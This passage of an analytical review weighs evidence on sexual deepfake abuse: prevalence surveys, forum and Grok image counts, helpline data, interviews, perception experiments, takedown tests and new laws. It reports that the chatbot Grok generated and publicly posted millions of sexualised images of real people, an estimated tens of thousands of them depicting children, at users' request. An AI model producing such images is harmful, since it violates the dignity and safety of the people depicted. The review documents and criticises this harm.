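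A larger share of the requests targeted private people (12,615 out of 16,876, or 75%). The researchers could match only 23% of requests to a fake in the same thread, though their face-matching software probably missed some replies. A count of requests therefore measures what users wanted more than what they got.

Cui and colleagues did not report how many of the images showed women, and they could not see private groups or the output of commercial services. Counts like theirs also include only the person whose face appears. Döring and Le point out that pornography performers are a second group of victims, because people use their material in deepfakes without their consent.

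Other researchers count posts. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, found 104,418 posts by 12,151 contributors in the deepfake section of one forum, more than twice the 48,734 posts on a well-known deepfake site that closed in May 2025. The section accepts only fakes of people it considers well known enough, so the count largely excludes private individuals, however often they are targeted elsewhere. On a second forum they counted 359,400 posts, but these include everything users had labelled as AI-generated or as showing a celebrity, so some may contain real photographs or pictures of invented people.

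### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress or sexualise people in real photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *New York Times*, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

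The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a higher figure from a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. Scaling up to the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days gives about 3.0 million, with a sampling error of about 30,000 either way. The group's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less precise, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, because it is based on only 101 images.

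The two totals differ mainly because the campaign group counted men and children as well as women, covered two more days, and treated underwear or swimwear as sexualised. A respondent in Henry's survey might not call a fake bikini picture an intimate image. Neither team could tell how many different people appeared in the images, or how many of them had consented. Elon Musk, who owns X, had shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

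Two smaller analyses give the split between men and women:

| Analysis | What the researchers counted | Share showing or targeting women |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing, in 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | 81% |
| CIR | Sexualised requests during one hour on 7 January | 79% |

The first comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the research group AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected the images without filtering them by content. The second comes from *Grok'd*, by the investigations group CIR, which counted 1,168 requests about women and 457 about men. It found that 98% of the requests about women (about 1,145) and 66% of those about men (about 302) were sexualised. CIR found the requests by searching for keywords and warns that this biases the sample, but its result is close to Bouchaud's.

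Henry's respondents probably answered in 2024 or 2025, so these images probably did not contribute to the 7% in her study. They would not have raised it much anyway. Even if each of the 1.8 million images had shown a different woman living in one of the three countries, those women would have been about 1% of the women there. The real share must be far lower, because people use X all over the world and some women appeared repeatedly.

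The episode makes the survey's numbers easier to believe. If 4.3% of adults in the three countries have had a fake made of them, that is nearly 15 million people. Grok produced about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, compared with 590 items a day from a message board. At Grok's rate, a single service could make 15 million images in about eleven weeks.

The Grok estimates leave out images that people made privately. Conger and colleagues note that X's restrictions in January did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual content out of public view. The estimates also depend on the dates they cover. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026), the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch,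 Marsh says that the problem on X extends well beyond Grok and that X blocked the group's research into it.

### Complaints

The Revenge Porn Helpline, a British charity service for adults, counted 24,786 reports in 2025, according to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*. But 20,396 of these were sessions with a chatbot on its website, and one person may have opened several. The other 4,390 were direct contacts by phone or email, from 1,890 women, 1,615 men and about 900 people whose gender the helpline did not know.

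Only 63 of the reports concerned the sharing of synthetic sexual images, up from 58 in 2024. If 4.4% of British adults have had a fake shared, as in the survey's three countries combined, that is about 2.4 million people. Even if only a tenth of those cases happened in 2025, the helpline received reports of roughly one in 3,800 of them.

Mortimer, who runs the helpline, attributes the low number to victims often not knowing about the images, and told Forensic Focus, a news site for digital investigators, that the vast majority don't know. That may be right, but it can't explain the gap between the helpline and the survey, because everyone who reported abuse in the survey knew about it. Most of them must have gone elsewhere or sought no help, unless many of the survey's answers were wrong. Some may have contacted the helpline about a threat, which it logs separately as sextortion or as a threat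 to share images.

Helpline staff asked websites to remove 20,841 images for clients who came in 2025, and 98.9% of those images showed women. This is an average of 10.9 images per female client and 0.13 per male client. Nearly all of the helpline's cases involve real images, so these figures describe image-based abuse in general.

Complaints in other countries are also more evenly split between men and women than the images are. NMHH's *Internet Hotline* reports that at least as many men as women asked the Hungarian media regulator's legal service for help with misused intimate images in 2024 and 2025. Earlier requests, it says, had all come from women. It also reports that men make up nearly 40% of victims in the Dutch hotline's figures.

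These complaints fit the ten-country survey, in which men and women were equally likely to have experienced image-based abuse of any kind. But the figures for AI-generated abuse conflict. Revenge Porn Helpline's *How intimate image abuse predominantly affects women in the UK* (2026) reports that women were 84% of the people who had synthetic sexual images of them shared, whereas about 73% of the victims in Henry's study were men.

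### Women in the images, men in the survey

At the rates in Henry's study, a group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women would include 102 male and 38 female victims. If 96% of public images show women, there are 24 images of women for every image of a man. The average female victim would then have to appear in about 64 times as many public images as the average male victim (24 × 102 ÷ 38).

The result is very sensitive to the share of images that show women:

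| Share of images showing women | Images per female victim for each image per male victim |
|---|---|
| 81% (Grok images of people in minimal clothing) | 11 |
| 96% (downloadable models) | 64 |
| 99% (2023 count) | 266 |

If male and female victims appeared in the same number of public images on average, 102 male victims would imply 2,448 female victims, which is impossible among 1,000 women. So either female victims appear in far more public images than male victims, or nearly all of the men's reports are wrong.

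#### Repeated images of the same women

Celebrities account for some of the repetition. Cui and colleagues found 2,700 celebrities in about 10,700 items, an average of about four items per celebrity. The ten most frequent targets appeared in nearly 170 items each. Few of these celebrities are likely to answer an online survey.

But repeated images of famous women cannot explain most of the gap. Suppose every celebrity item on the message board showed a woman, and the private people in the other items were 73% men, as in Henry's study. Women would then appear in about 59% of all items, far below 96%. The Grok images are further evidence. Women were 81% of the people in minimal clothing, even though Bouchaud found public figures in only 6% of the images and the six people who appeared most often were all men.

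Ordinary women also appear repeatedly. The helpline reported an average of 10.9 images per female client and 0.13 per male client, a ratio of roughly 80 to 1. If the same ratio held for the victims in Henry's study, women would appear in about 97% of the images. Mortimer writes that there tend to be more intimate images of a woman than of a man, and that people spread the women's images across more sites.

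The number of images per woman may vary widely around that average. The helpline's female clients included some whose professional content had leaked, and a few people with hundreds of images each could account for much of the total. Fakes may also be reposted less widely, since Cui and colleagues found that items showing private people rarely left the thread where they first appeared. The same team could test this explanation by using face matching to group its images by person and reporting the typical number of images for private women and private men.

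#### Threats against men that never reach a website

More than half of the helpline's male clients (53.3%) sought help with sextortion for money. In a typical case, a criminal gang abroad records a man during a sexual video call and threatens to send the recording to his friends. If he pays or blocks the blackmailer, nothing may ever appear in public. UK Safer Internet Centre's *Sextortion Report*, an earlier analysis of 127 sextortion clients, found that about 85% were men.

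Threats that nobody carried out can account for at most half of the gap. At the survey's rates, 140 of 2,000 adults would be victims and 88 would report that someone had shared an image, so at most 52 would be victims without any sharing that they knew of. If all 52 were men, 50 male victims would remain, and the number of images needed per female victim would fall from 64 to about 32.

The helpline's records also suggest that sharing explains only part of the difference between women and men in the number of images. Images had been shared in 30.3% of women's cases and 12% of men's, a ratio of 2.5, whereas the number of images per client differed by a factor of about 80. But a blackmailer who carries out a threat may send the picture to a man's relatives in private messages, where researchers would not count it. To measure this, Henry's team could publish the rates for each act separately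 for men and women, and ask future respondents whether the image appeared on a public site or only in messages.

#### Women who do not know

The survey may miss more women than men, because someone who posts a fake online, unlike a blackmailer, does not have to contact the target. Most requests on the message board concern private people and the results rarely spread, which supports this idea. Mortimer's view that most victims are unaware also supports it, but nobody has measured how many are.

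If half of all female victims didn't know they were victims and every male victim did, there would be 76 female victims per 1,000 women, and each would need 32 times as many images as a male victim, instead of 64 times. Even if all 1,000 women were victims, each would still need more than twice as many. Lack of awareness can therefore reduce the gap considerably, but it can't close it alone.

Police who seize a collection of fakes and identify the people in it could provide better evidence by recording whether each person already knew about the fakes when notified. If a much larger share of the men than of the women knew, the survey's gender gap would be misleading.

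#### Who asks for help

Differences in who seeks help affect counts of complaints and removal requests, but not counts of images on a message board. Women make up 84% of the helpline's clients with shared synthetic images, or about five women for every man. The survey found 2.7 male victims for every female victim, so to produce the helpline's ratio, female victims would need to be about 14 times as likely as male victims to contact the helpline and have their case recorded in this category.

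The way the helpline classifies cases could account for much of the high share of women. The 84% is based on perhaps 60 people, about 50 women and ten men. The helpline also had about 860 male clients who came about sextortion. If one in 20 of them had been threatened with a fake rather than a real recording, about as many men as women would have been affected by AI-generated images. The helpline could check this by noting in each case, including sextortion cases, whether AI was involved.

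Men may also be less willing to ask for help or request an image's removal. Victims answered survey questions about both, so publishing the answers separately for men and women could partly show whether this is true.

#### False positives

If men and women are equally likely to wrongly report being victims, the conflict between the figures grows. At a false-positive rate of 3%, the average female victim would have to appear in more than 200 times as many images as the average male victim for the figures to agree.

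Mistaken yes answers help explain the gap only if men give more of them than women. If 6.7% of the men who were not victims said yes by mistake and no women did, the true rates would be equal at 3.8%, and the number of images needed would fall from 64 to 24. To remove the gap entirely, about 100 of the 102 male victims would have to have answered yes by mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the 71% of male victims who reported a negative reaction. A smaller excess of mistakes among men is plausible, since more men than women said they were untroubled or amused. Researchers could compare men's and women's error rates with an absurd question like Pew's, or ask each victim to describe what happened and check whether men's accounts fit the definition less often.

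#### Several explanations at once

Several explanations could each account for part of the gap. Suppose that 20 of the 102 men answered yes by mistake and another 40 received threats but had no image shared, which leaves 42. Suppose also that for each of the 38 women who reported abuse, there is another who doesn't know she was a victim, which makes 76. To explain the rest of the gap, the women would need to appear in about 13 times as many public images per person as the men.

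A difference of that size is within the range the helpline sees. If all the images it reported were of clients who came because someone had shared their images, it reported about 36 for each of those women and about one for each of those men. Those images are mostly real, however, and no published count gives the same figures for AI-generated images of private people.

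## Interviews and experiments

Surveys and image counts show how often this abuse happens but reveal little about why. In June 2024 four researchers, Asher Flynn, Anastasia Powell, Asia Eaton and Adrian Scott, held long interviews with 25 Australians, of whom 10 had made and shared sexual deepfakes and 15 were victims. That November the same four ran an experiment on how 1,925 people judge someone who appears in a deepfake.

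### What perpetrators and victims said

Flynn et al. recruited interviewees through a company that sent invitations to people on its database. Nobody knows how many invitations went out. Thirty-three people said they qualified, and 25 took part for a small payment. Ten were perpetrators, eight of them men, and 15 were victims, 11 of them women. The interviews were audio calls that lasted 48 minutes on average. Where possible, the interviewer was the same gender as the interviewee, because the team had learned from earlier work that male perpetrators tend to tell other men more.

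Seven of the perpetrators had also used real images to abuse someone. Victims and perpetrators described four motives for the abuse: money, curiosity about the technology, revenge and the approval of friends. Only perpetrators mentioned curiosity. Money came up only among victims, four of whom said a blackmailer had demanded it. Professional blackmailers are probably missing from the sample, as in the three-country survey.

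Revenge came up as a motive only when a relationship had ended or someone had turned down an advance. One man, angry at an ex-partner he said had cheated on him, created dating profiles in the ex-partner's name and posted fakes on them. Another sent fakes of a woman he had been involved with to chat groups at their workplace and to a group that included her adult daughter.

The cases involving friends were different. One man made fakes of male friends for stag parties. Another made one of a male friend whom others were already teasing for seeming gay. A third described the real photos of women he had passed around as trophies, but said his fakes won him praise for his skill. These accounts support the idea that joking among male friends helps explain why sharers in the survey named more men than women. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised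 deepfake abuse* notes that women were often the targets when the motive was to harm, control or sexualise someone.

Many perpetrators accepted that sexual deepfakes can hurt people, but did not accept that their own had. One objected to fakes passed off as real but thought obvious jokes were harmless. Another called his images "art". A third belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures of a member's ex-girlfriend. The group considered her "fair game" because she had posted the originals on a subscription site.

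Flynn et al. link these excuses to "techniques of neutralization", a theory Gresham Sykes and David Matza published in 1957. According to the theory, people who accept a rule can still break it without much guilt if they tell themselves that nobody got hurt, that the victim deserved it or that they owed it to their friends.

Most victims learned about the images from the perpetrator or from people they knew. One woman was at work when she began getting messages about an account someone had opened in her name. Another got a link from a stranger and still does not know who it was. Some victims played down the abuse. One said she wondered whether the perpetrator was really bad, because he had never harmed her physically. Three tried to report the abuse to the police, who took no action.

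These findings can't be used to estimate rates. Four of 15 victims is 27%, but even if the sample had been random, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. It was not random, because everyone in the sample had joined a company's database and was willing to talk about sexual abuse. Every perpetrator had also shared images, so the sample leaves out people who keep their fakes to themselves.

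Men were about 73% of the victims in the three-country survey but only four of the 15 victims here. Men may be less willing to describe such an experience to an interviewer. Some men who tick "yes" in a survey may also have no such experience to describe. Flynn et al. treat the imbalance as a limitation of their recruitment, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analysed 134 unprompted Reddit posts: 30 by perpetrators, 43 by victims and 61 by bystanders who had found out about images of someone else. In 54 posts, the bystander was the perpetrator's current or former partner. One woman discovered that her partner had made fakes of his exes, acquaintances and a mutual friend, and agonised over whether to tell them. The survey's 7% does not include women like her, because the images show someone else.

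One perpetrator on Reddit, who said he had neither shared nor kept the images he made, felt so guilty that he had thought about suicide. Flynn's interviewees expressed little guilt. Their friends' approval may have reduced their guilt, but people who feel guilty may also be more likely to post on a confessions forum than to sign up for a paid interview.

### How observers judge a victim

*Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, by Eaton, Scott and colleagues, describes an experiment that tested whether people judge the same act differently depending on who the victim is. Each participant saw one of six AI-generated nude images, each showing a Black, East Asian or white woman or man who does not exist. The team told participants to imagine that someone had made the image from a clothed photo on the person's social media page and posted it there.

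Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how far the victim was to blame, how responsible the perpetrator was and how much harm the victim suffered. They gave separate ratings for making the image and for sharing it. One blame item was the statement that people who post a photo online give up the right to decide whether it becomes a deepfake. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and removed people who rushed or failed attention checks.

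The table gives the main differences. The last column shows each difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings varied, so that the differences can be compared.

| Rating | Groups compared | Averages | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from making | Female and male victims | 4.17 and 4.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Harm from sharing | Female and male victims | 4.22 and 4.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
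| Harm from making | Female and male participants | 4.23 and 3.98 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Harm from sharing | Female and male participants | 4.28 and 4.01 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Perpetrator's responsibility for making | Female and male participants | 4.41 and 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Victim's blame for sharing | American and British participants | 2.71 and 2.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Participants expected female victims to suffer slightly more than male victims. The difference was 0.2 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating of a female victim's suffering would be higher than one of a male victim's about 56% of the time. The participant's own gender affected the ratings nearly twice as much as the victim's.

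The paper states that the victim's gender explained 2% of the variation in harm ratings, but its test statistics imply slightly less than 1%.

Eight of the 12 predictions failed, including all four about blaming the victim. Participants did not blame female victims more than male victims, or Black victims more than others. The paper also reports that men did not blame victims more than women did, but this result is doubtful. Its averages for sharing are 2.61 among men and 2.34 among women, a difference that should easily have been statistically significant in a sample this large, so at least one of the published numbers is probably wrong.

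The woman's race made a difference in one case, when American participants rated the harm of making a fake. They expected a Black woman to suffer less (3.78) than an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11). Eaton and colleagues had predicted this, which makes it more credible. But only about 115 people saw each image and the pattern did not clearly hold for sharing, so the finding needs to be replicated.

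The experiment's main strength is that it varied the victim while keeping the image and story much the same. Its main weakness is that participants rated a stranger they knew to be invented, which is easier than deciding what to say to a colleague whose picture is being passed around the office. Some may also have guessed that the study was about race and answered carefully. The three harm items were not very consistent with one another, and such noise tends to make real differences look smaller.

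For all six images, the question also focuses on the person whose face appears. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ* points out that researchers have almost entirely ignored the people whose bodies are used in fakes, most of whom are sex workers.

### Partners, celebrities and private use

Henry and colleagues asked respondents in the three-country survey to judge different scenarios. Respondents found the abuse more unacceptable when the target was an intimate partner than when it was a celebrity. They were also more critical of images meant for distribution than of images made only for personal use.

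Fido and colleagues found much the same in earlier experiments with different participants, which PsyPost covered, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one panel. People judged the cases more leniently when the victim was famous or male, or when the creator kept the image for his own sexual use. Women in the first experiment judged cases involving celebrities and other victims alike, so the leniency towards fakes of celebrities in that experiment must have come from men.

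People might judge fakes of celebrities less harshly because they think fame involves giving up some privacy. But a partner who makes a fake also betrays someone's trust, so the difference could come from harsher judgment of the partner. A scenario about a stranger who is not famous would help to separate these explanations. Celebrities have met the attitude that fame means giving up some privacy. *What do you expect? (2026)*, an analysis of public statements by eight famous women and one non-binary celebrity, takes its title from the reply "What do you expect? You're part of the internet".

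The milder view of private use may reflect a belief that an image nobody else sees does no harm. But such images do not always stay secret. One woman in Le and Döring's sample found that her partner had been making fakes of her, and she became unsure whether she could stay with him.

### Why women may suffer more from the same act

Women in the three-country survey reacted more negatively than men. The widest gap in HealthDay's figures was in fear for their safety, at 24 percentage points. The difference between women and men has at least three possible explanations, which could all be partly true.

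One is that the acts differ, with more threats from strangers among men's cases and more sharing by people they know among women's. An older Australian survey of 4,274 people, described in The Conversation's *The picture of who is affected by 'revenge porn' is more complex*, allows a rough check because it reports fear separately for each act:

| What happened | Women afraid for their safety | Men afraid for their safety | Gap |
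|---|---|---|---|
| Someone took an image | 32% | 23% | 9 points |
| Someone distributed an image | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| Someone threatened to distribute an image | 50% | 42% | 8 points |

Threats frightened both sexes the most. So if men's cases of AI-generated abuse involve more threats, men should be more afraid, not less, unless a threat to share a fake is easier to dismiss than a threat to share a real photo. The gaps are also much smaller than the 24 points in the later survey. The type of act is unlikely to explain the difference by itself, but the perpetrator's relationship to the victim might. In the older survey, partners and ex-partners committed a larger share of the abuse of women than of men, and an angry ex may know where the victim lives.

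A second explanation, which UNN mentions, is that stigma and inequality make the same image more harmful to a woman than to a man. One woman interviewed said her ex-partner made fakes of her to control and humiliate her as she left him, so the fakes were part of a longer pattern of abuse. The experiment gives this explanation only limited support. Participants expected women to suffer more but did not blame them more, although a sexual double standard would predict more blame. However, participants knew the image was fake. A victim's neighbours may not know this, and may judge a woman more harshly than a man for a nude they believe is real.

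The third is that men admit to less harm than they feel. If people expect a man to laugh off a fake, he has a reason to say that he did. One of the Reddit threads is about a man blackmailers had threatened with realistic fakes. He was frightened enough to pay them repeatedly, but some commenters doubted his claim that AI was involved.

These expectations are probably too weak to explain the whole gap. In the survey, 88% of women and 71% of men reacted negatively, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations if the strength of reactions follows a bell curve. That is roughly three times the difference participants in the experiment expected. The comparison is crude because the survey measured victims' feelings and the experiment measured strangers' guesses. A better test would compare men and women who had experienced the same act, with the same kind of perpetrator and audience.

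### Why people call it a joke

Some of the survey respondents who shared images "for fun or as a joke" may not have realised that a fake could hurt anyone. Crest Advisory's British survey supports this possibility. According to DIGIT, it found a gap between what the public thinks and the impacts that victims describe, partly because people don't see the images as "real".

But ignorance of the harm can't be the usual reason, at least among men in general, because even the men in Eaton and colleagues' experiment rated the harm at about 4 out of 5. Perpetrators may be different, but Flynn's interviewees mostly understood the harm in other people's cases, so they seem more likely to have been making excuses than to have misunderstood it.

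Friends' reactions probably also matter. The man who valued praise for his skill said that nobody had told him not to send the images and that his group accepted the behaviour. He may have sincerely meant them as a joke at the time and only later used that as an excuse, but interviews held afterwards can't establish the order. Flynn's team also didn't interview the men whose friends had made images of them as stag-party jokes, so the claim that everybody found the images funny comes only from the people who made them.

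Some victims also used the word "joke". One woman called what had happened to her "a very stupid joke that went too far" and did not think the man had meant to destroy her. Flynn et al. suggest that playing the abuse down may help victims cope, so a victim who says in a survey that a fake was funny may still have been hurt by it.

### Whether a known fake still harms

Fakes do some of their harm by deceiving people. One of Flynn's interviewees said a friend had threatened to make a fake of her and tell people she had sent it to him, because nobody would know the difference. If deception were the only source of harm, a clear label saying "AI-generated" would remove most of it.

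In *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, Fisher (2026) argues that an image can hurt even when everyone knows it is fake. He compares this to looking down from a tall building and feeling terrified despite knowing you are safe. Philosophers call such emotions "recalcitrant" because they persist despite what a person believes. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who saw fakes of herself, said she knew that they were AI but that they felt very realistic. Victims quoted in The Conversation's *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them* (2026) said that the images let others "see them naked".

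Fisher's other argument is that, even though the picture is fake, someone really did decide to show the person naked, and may have done so to humiliate her in public. On this view even a crude fake could hurt, whereas the argument from emotion implies that distress will grow as the images become more convincing.

The evidence that these images do harm even when nobody is fooled comes mostly from individual accounts. The experiment adds a little, since participants who knew the image was fake still rated the harm at around 4 out of 5, but they may have been imagining other viewers who would be fooled. Henry's team could test the question more directly by asking victims how realistic the image was and whether the people who saw it believed it. If victims were nearly as distressed when everyone who saw the image knew it was fake, deception could not be the main cause of their distress.

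## What the evidence shows about prevention, removal and law

Henry concluded from the 2026 study that "regulation and new laws are not enough". In comments to HealthDay, she also called for better education, accessible support for victims and safety measures that companies build into AI tools from the start. In earlier recommendations on sextortion, Henry, Ray and Stevens gave the state a larger role, asking for new laws, prevention education and better police responses.

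The survey supports part of this. Removal helps victims only if they know about the image and it is somewhere a company can delete it. More than a third of the victims did not report any sharing, and about half had faced a threat. A takedown form would have been useless to many of them, which is a good reason to try to stop people from making the images at all.

But the survey did not test whether safeguards in AI tools would achieve that. It also can't show that the newest laws are inadequate, because respondents probably answered in 2024 or 2025, before most of the current British and American rules took effect. How to divide the burden between companies, lawmakers and schools also depends on costs and how much people value free expression. Henry's view may well be right, but it is a policy judgment that needs other evidence to support it.

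### Reporting and removal

In the ten-country survey, Umbach and colleagues reported that victims of image-based abuse who took action were more likely to find it unhelpful than helpful. Confronting the perpetrator, the most common step, helped about half the time. Nearly a third of victims (30.9%) told nobody. One Dutch woman thought she could do nothing because the images had never appeared online, and a Mexican man kept quiet so that people would not see him as weak. Others said the abuse had happened years earlier, when there were fewer places to get help.

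Whether a report helps depends on what the victim wanted. Among those who reported, 36.3% wanted the images taken down, 32.5% wanted the perpetrator punished, 27.0% wanted emotional support and 24.3% wanted to find out who was responsible. Removing an image within an hour could still disappoint most of them. Victims with the worst cases may also try the most remedies, which would make each remedy look less effective than it is. The low ratings are therefore good evidence of dissatisfaction but weaker evidence that reporting made no difference.

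Victims of fakes may be more willing to report than victims whose real pictures were shared. *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence* (Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka, 2026) suggests that victims of fakes blame themselves less because they never took an intimate picture. That would fit the relatively high reporting rate in the three-country survey. However, the researchers interviewed only six survivors in Mexico, two of whom had experienced AI-generated abuse.

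In *Reporting Non-consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as nonconsensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the other 25 in more than three weeks. American copyright law gives platforms a strong reason to act on copyright reports, and at the time no federal law did the same for intimate images. Most victims can't use copyright, because the person shown in a fake rarely owns the rights to it. Thakker (2026), in *Regulating Deepfake Porn Impacts the Sex Work Industry*, points out that even sex workers may not own the rights to films they appear in.

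The Take It Down Act now gives American platforms a similar reason to act on reports of intimate images. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer regulator that enforces this duty, says in a notice carried by Hays Post (2026) that the duty covers deepfakes and copies of the image. Newsroom America reported on 20 May that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) to tell victims where to complain about platforms that miss the deadline.

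None of this shows how often platforms comply. Repeating the test on X would help, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test since the deadline took effect.

Thakker also worries about platforms removing too much. The Act does not require them to verify who is making a request, so a stranger could use it to take down images that a sex worker published by choice. After Congress passed laws against online prostitution advertising in 2018, several websites banned sex workers altogether, and many sex workers lost income. The number of removals would not reveal this kind of harm, because it would include wrongful removals as successes.

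Platforms often look for further copies by hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. This can stop a reported fake from reappearing and spare the victim from having to find each copy. But a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, as Arora and colleagues note, so hash matching does little to prevent the first upload.

Some frightened victims pay for help. In October 2026 the FTC obtained a temporary court order that shut down an Ohio company it accuses of defrauding sextortion victims of more than $60 million over three years. According to Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted*, customers paid between $1,499 and $20,000 for services the company often did not deliver. The company's lawyers said they would oppose the order. StopNCII.org, a hash-matching service, is free for adults.

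### The law in Australia, the UK and the US

The table summarises the main rules for images of adults. The British criminal offences are those of England and Wales.

| | Australia | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image | Varies by state | Crime since 6 February 2026 | Not covered by the Take It Down Act; varies by state |
| Sharing it | Federal crime, with deepfakes expressly included since September 2024 | Crime under the current offence since 31 January 2024 | Federal crime since May 2025 |
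| Threatening to share it | Federal civil penalties; criminal law varies by state | Crime | Federal crime since May 2025 |
| Supplying the tools | Government announced a ban in September 2025 | Crime since 29 June 2026 | No federal ban; Minnesota's ban on hold since 2 October 2026 |
| Duties on platforms | Removal within 24 hours of a regulator's notice, under the Online Safety Act 2021 | Duty to tackle illegal images; 48-hour limit proposed | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request since 19 May 2026 |

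Australia's 24-hour deadline starts when the regulator issues a notice, so a victim may wait more than a day after first complaining. In early 2025, Umbach and colleagues wrote that every Australian jurisdiction except Tasmania had a specific law on image-based sexual abuse.

Lawtons' *What is the Law on Explicit Deepfakes in the UK?* gives a maximum sentence of two years for sharing or threatening to share an image. Parliament approved the offence of making an image in the summer of 2025, but according to Olliers' *New Law Criminalises Deepfake Creation*, it took effect only in February 2026. Asking someone else to make an image became a crime at the same time. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes the government's decision to act to the controversy over Grok.

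Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes or supplies a tool for creating such images can go to prison for up to three years. The offence covers a tool if a reasonable person would consider it to be for that use. Suppliers have a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without the depicted person's consent. This is close to Henry's recommendation, since a company that builds in safeguards from the outset will find the defence easier to use. Courts will still have to decide how far the offence covers general-purpose image software. Police received guidance only on 15 October, in the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), so it is too early to judge the law's effect.

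In Britain, the regulator Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. In November, Ofcom (2026) proposed a 48-hour limit for removing reported images and is consulting on it until 20 January 2027. By then it had also opened two investigations into companies it suspects of failing to use hash matching, and was writing to more than 1,000 services about their obligations.

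#### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota went further than the federal government by targeting the tools. Its law, which Governor Tim Walz signed in May 2026, took effect on 1 August. It bars website operators and developers from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*. The law also bans advertising for such tools. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* gives the maximum penalty as $500,000, whereas FOX 9's *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI* (2026) describes that sum as a minimum for damages.

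Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued in late July, arguing that the law violates the right to free speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that a federal judge refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while xAI's appeal continues. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

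So neither court has settled the free speech question. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt thinks such apps are harmful, but that the law is far too broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional". A narrower law might survive. The definition quoted in Engadget's *Judge refuses xAI's request to stop a Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* (2026) depends on what an image shows and how realistic it looks, while the British defence depends on what the supplier did to prevent use without consent.

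### Whether laws deter people

The ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues does not show whether laws reduce image-based abuse. They found high rates in some countries with comprehensive laws, and suggest that the laws may not reduce abuse, especially if the authorities apply them poorly. But most of the countries had laws against sharing intimate images, so there were few without such laws to compare them with. Countries with more abuse may also pass laws sooner, so strict laws and high rates could go together even if the laws worked.

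A survey that asks adults whether they have been victims at any time since age 18 would also take years to show that a law was working. Suppose 1% of adults become victims for the first time each year for ten years, and a new law then cuts that to 0.5%. Two years later, the share of adults who have ever been victims will have risen from 10% to 11%, compared with 12% without the law.

A more informative study, by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, tracked posting on three websites that host sexual deepfakes from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared posting before and after 28 April 2025, when the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. A well-known deepfake site closed a week later. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they combined other pornographic sections of each website into a mix in which posting had followed the same path as in the deepfake section before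 28 April.

Posting went up:

| Website and section | Average weekly change against the estimate | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| First forum, deepfakes | 737 more posts | Yes |
| Second forum, AI-generated images | 103 more posts | Yes |
| Second forum, other fakes | 17 more posts | No |
| Second forum, celebrities | 65 fewer posts | No |
| Message board, requests | 3,294 more posts | Borderline |

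The message board result is borderline because there were only nine other sections to compare, so even the most extreme result possible would turn up by chance one time in ten. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the section studied, 86.1% were requests for sexual fakes.

The study is good evidence that these two events did not reduce posting on the remaining websites, but it does not establish that the law's passage "caused" the increases, as it states. The closure alone could have sent users elsewhere, and on the first forum the rise began in mid-March, before either event. But some of the increase was probably new activity. The closed site had averaged fewer than 200 posts a week over its life, so users moving from it would not easily account for 737 extra posts on one forum, unless the site had become much busier towards the end.

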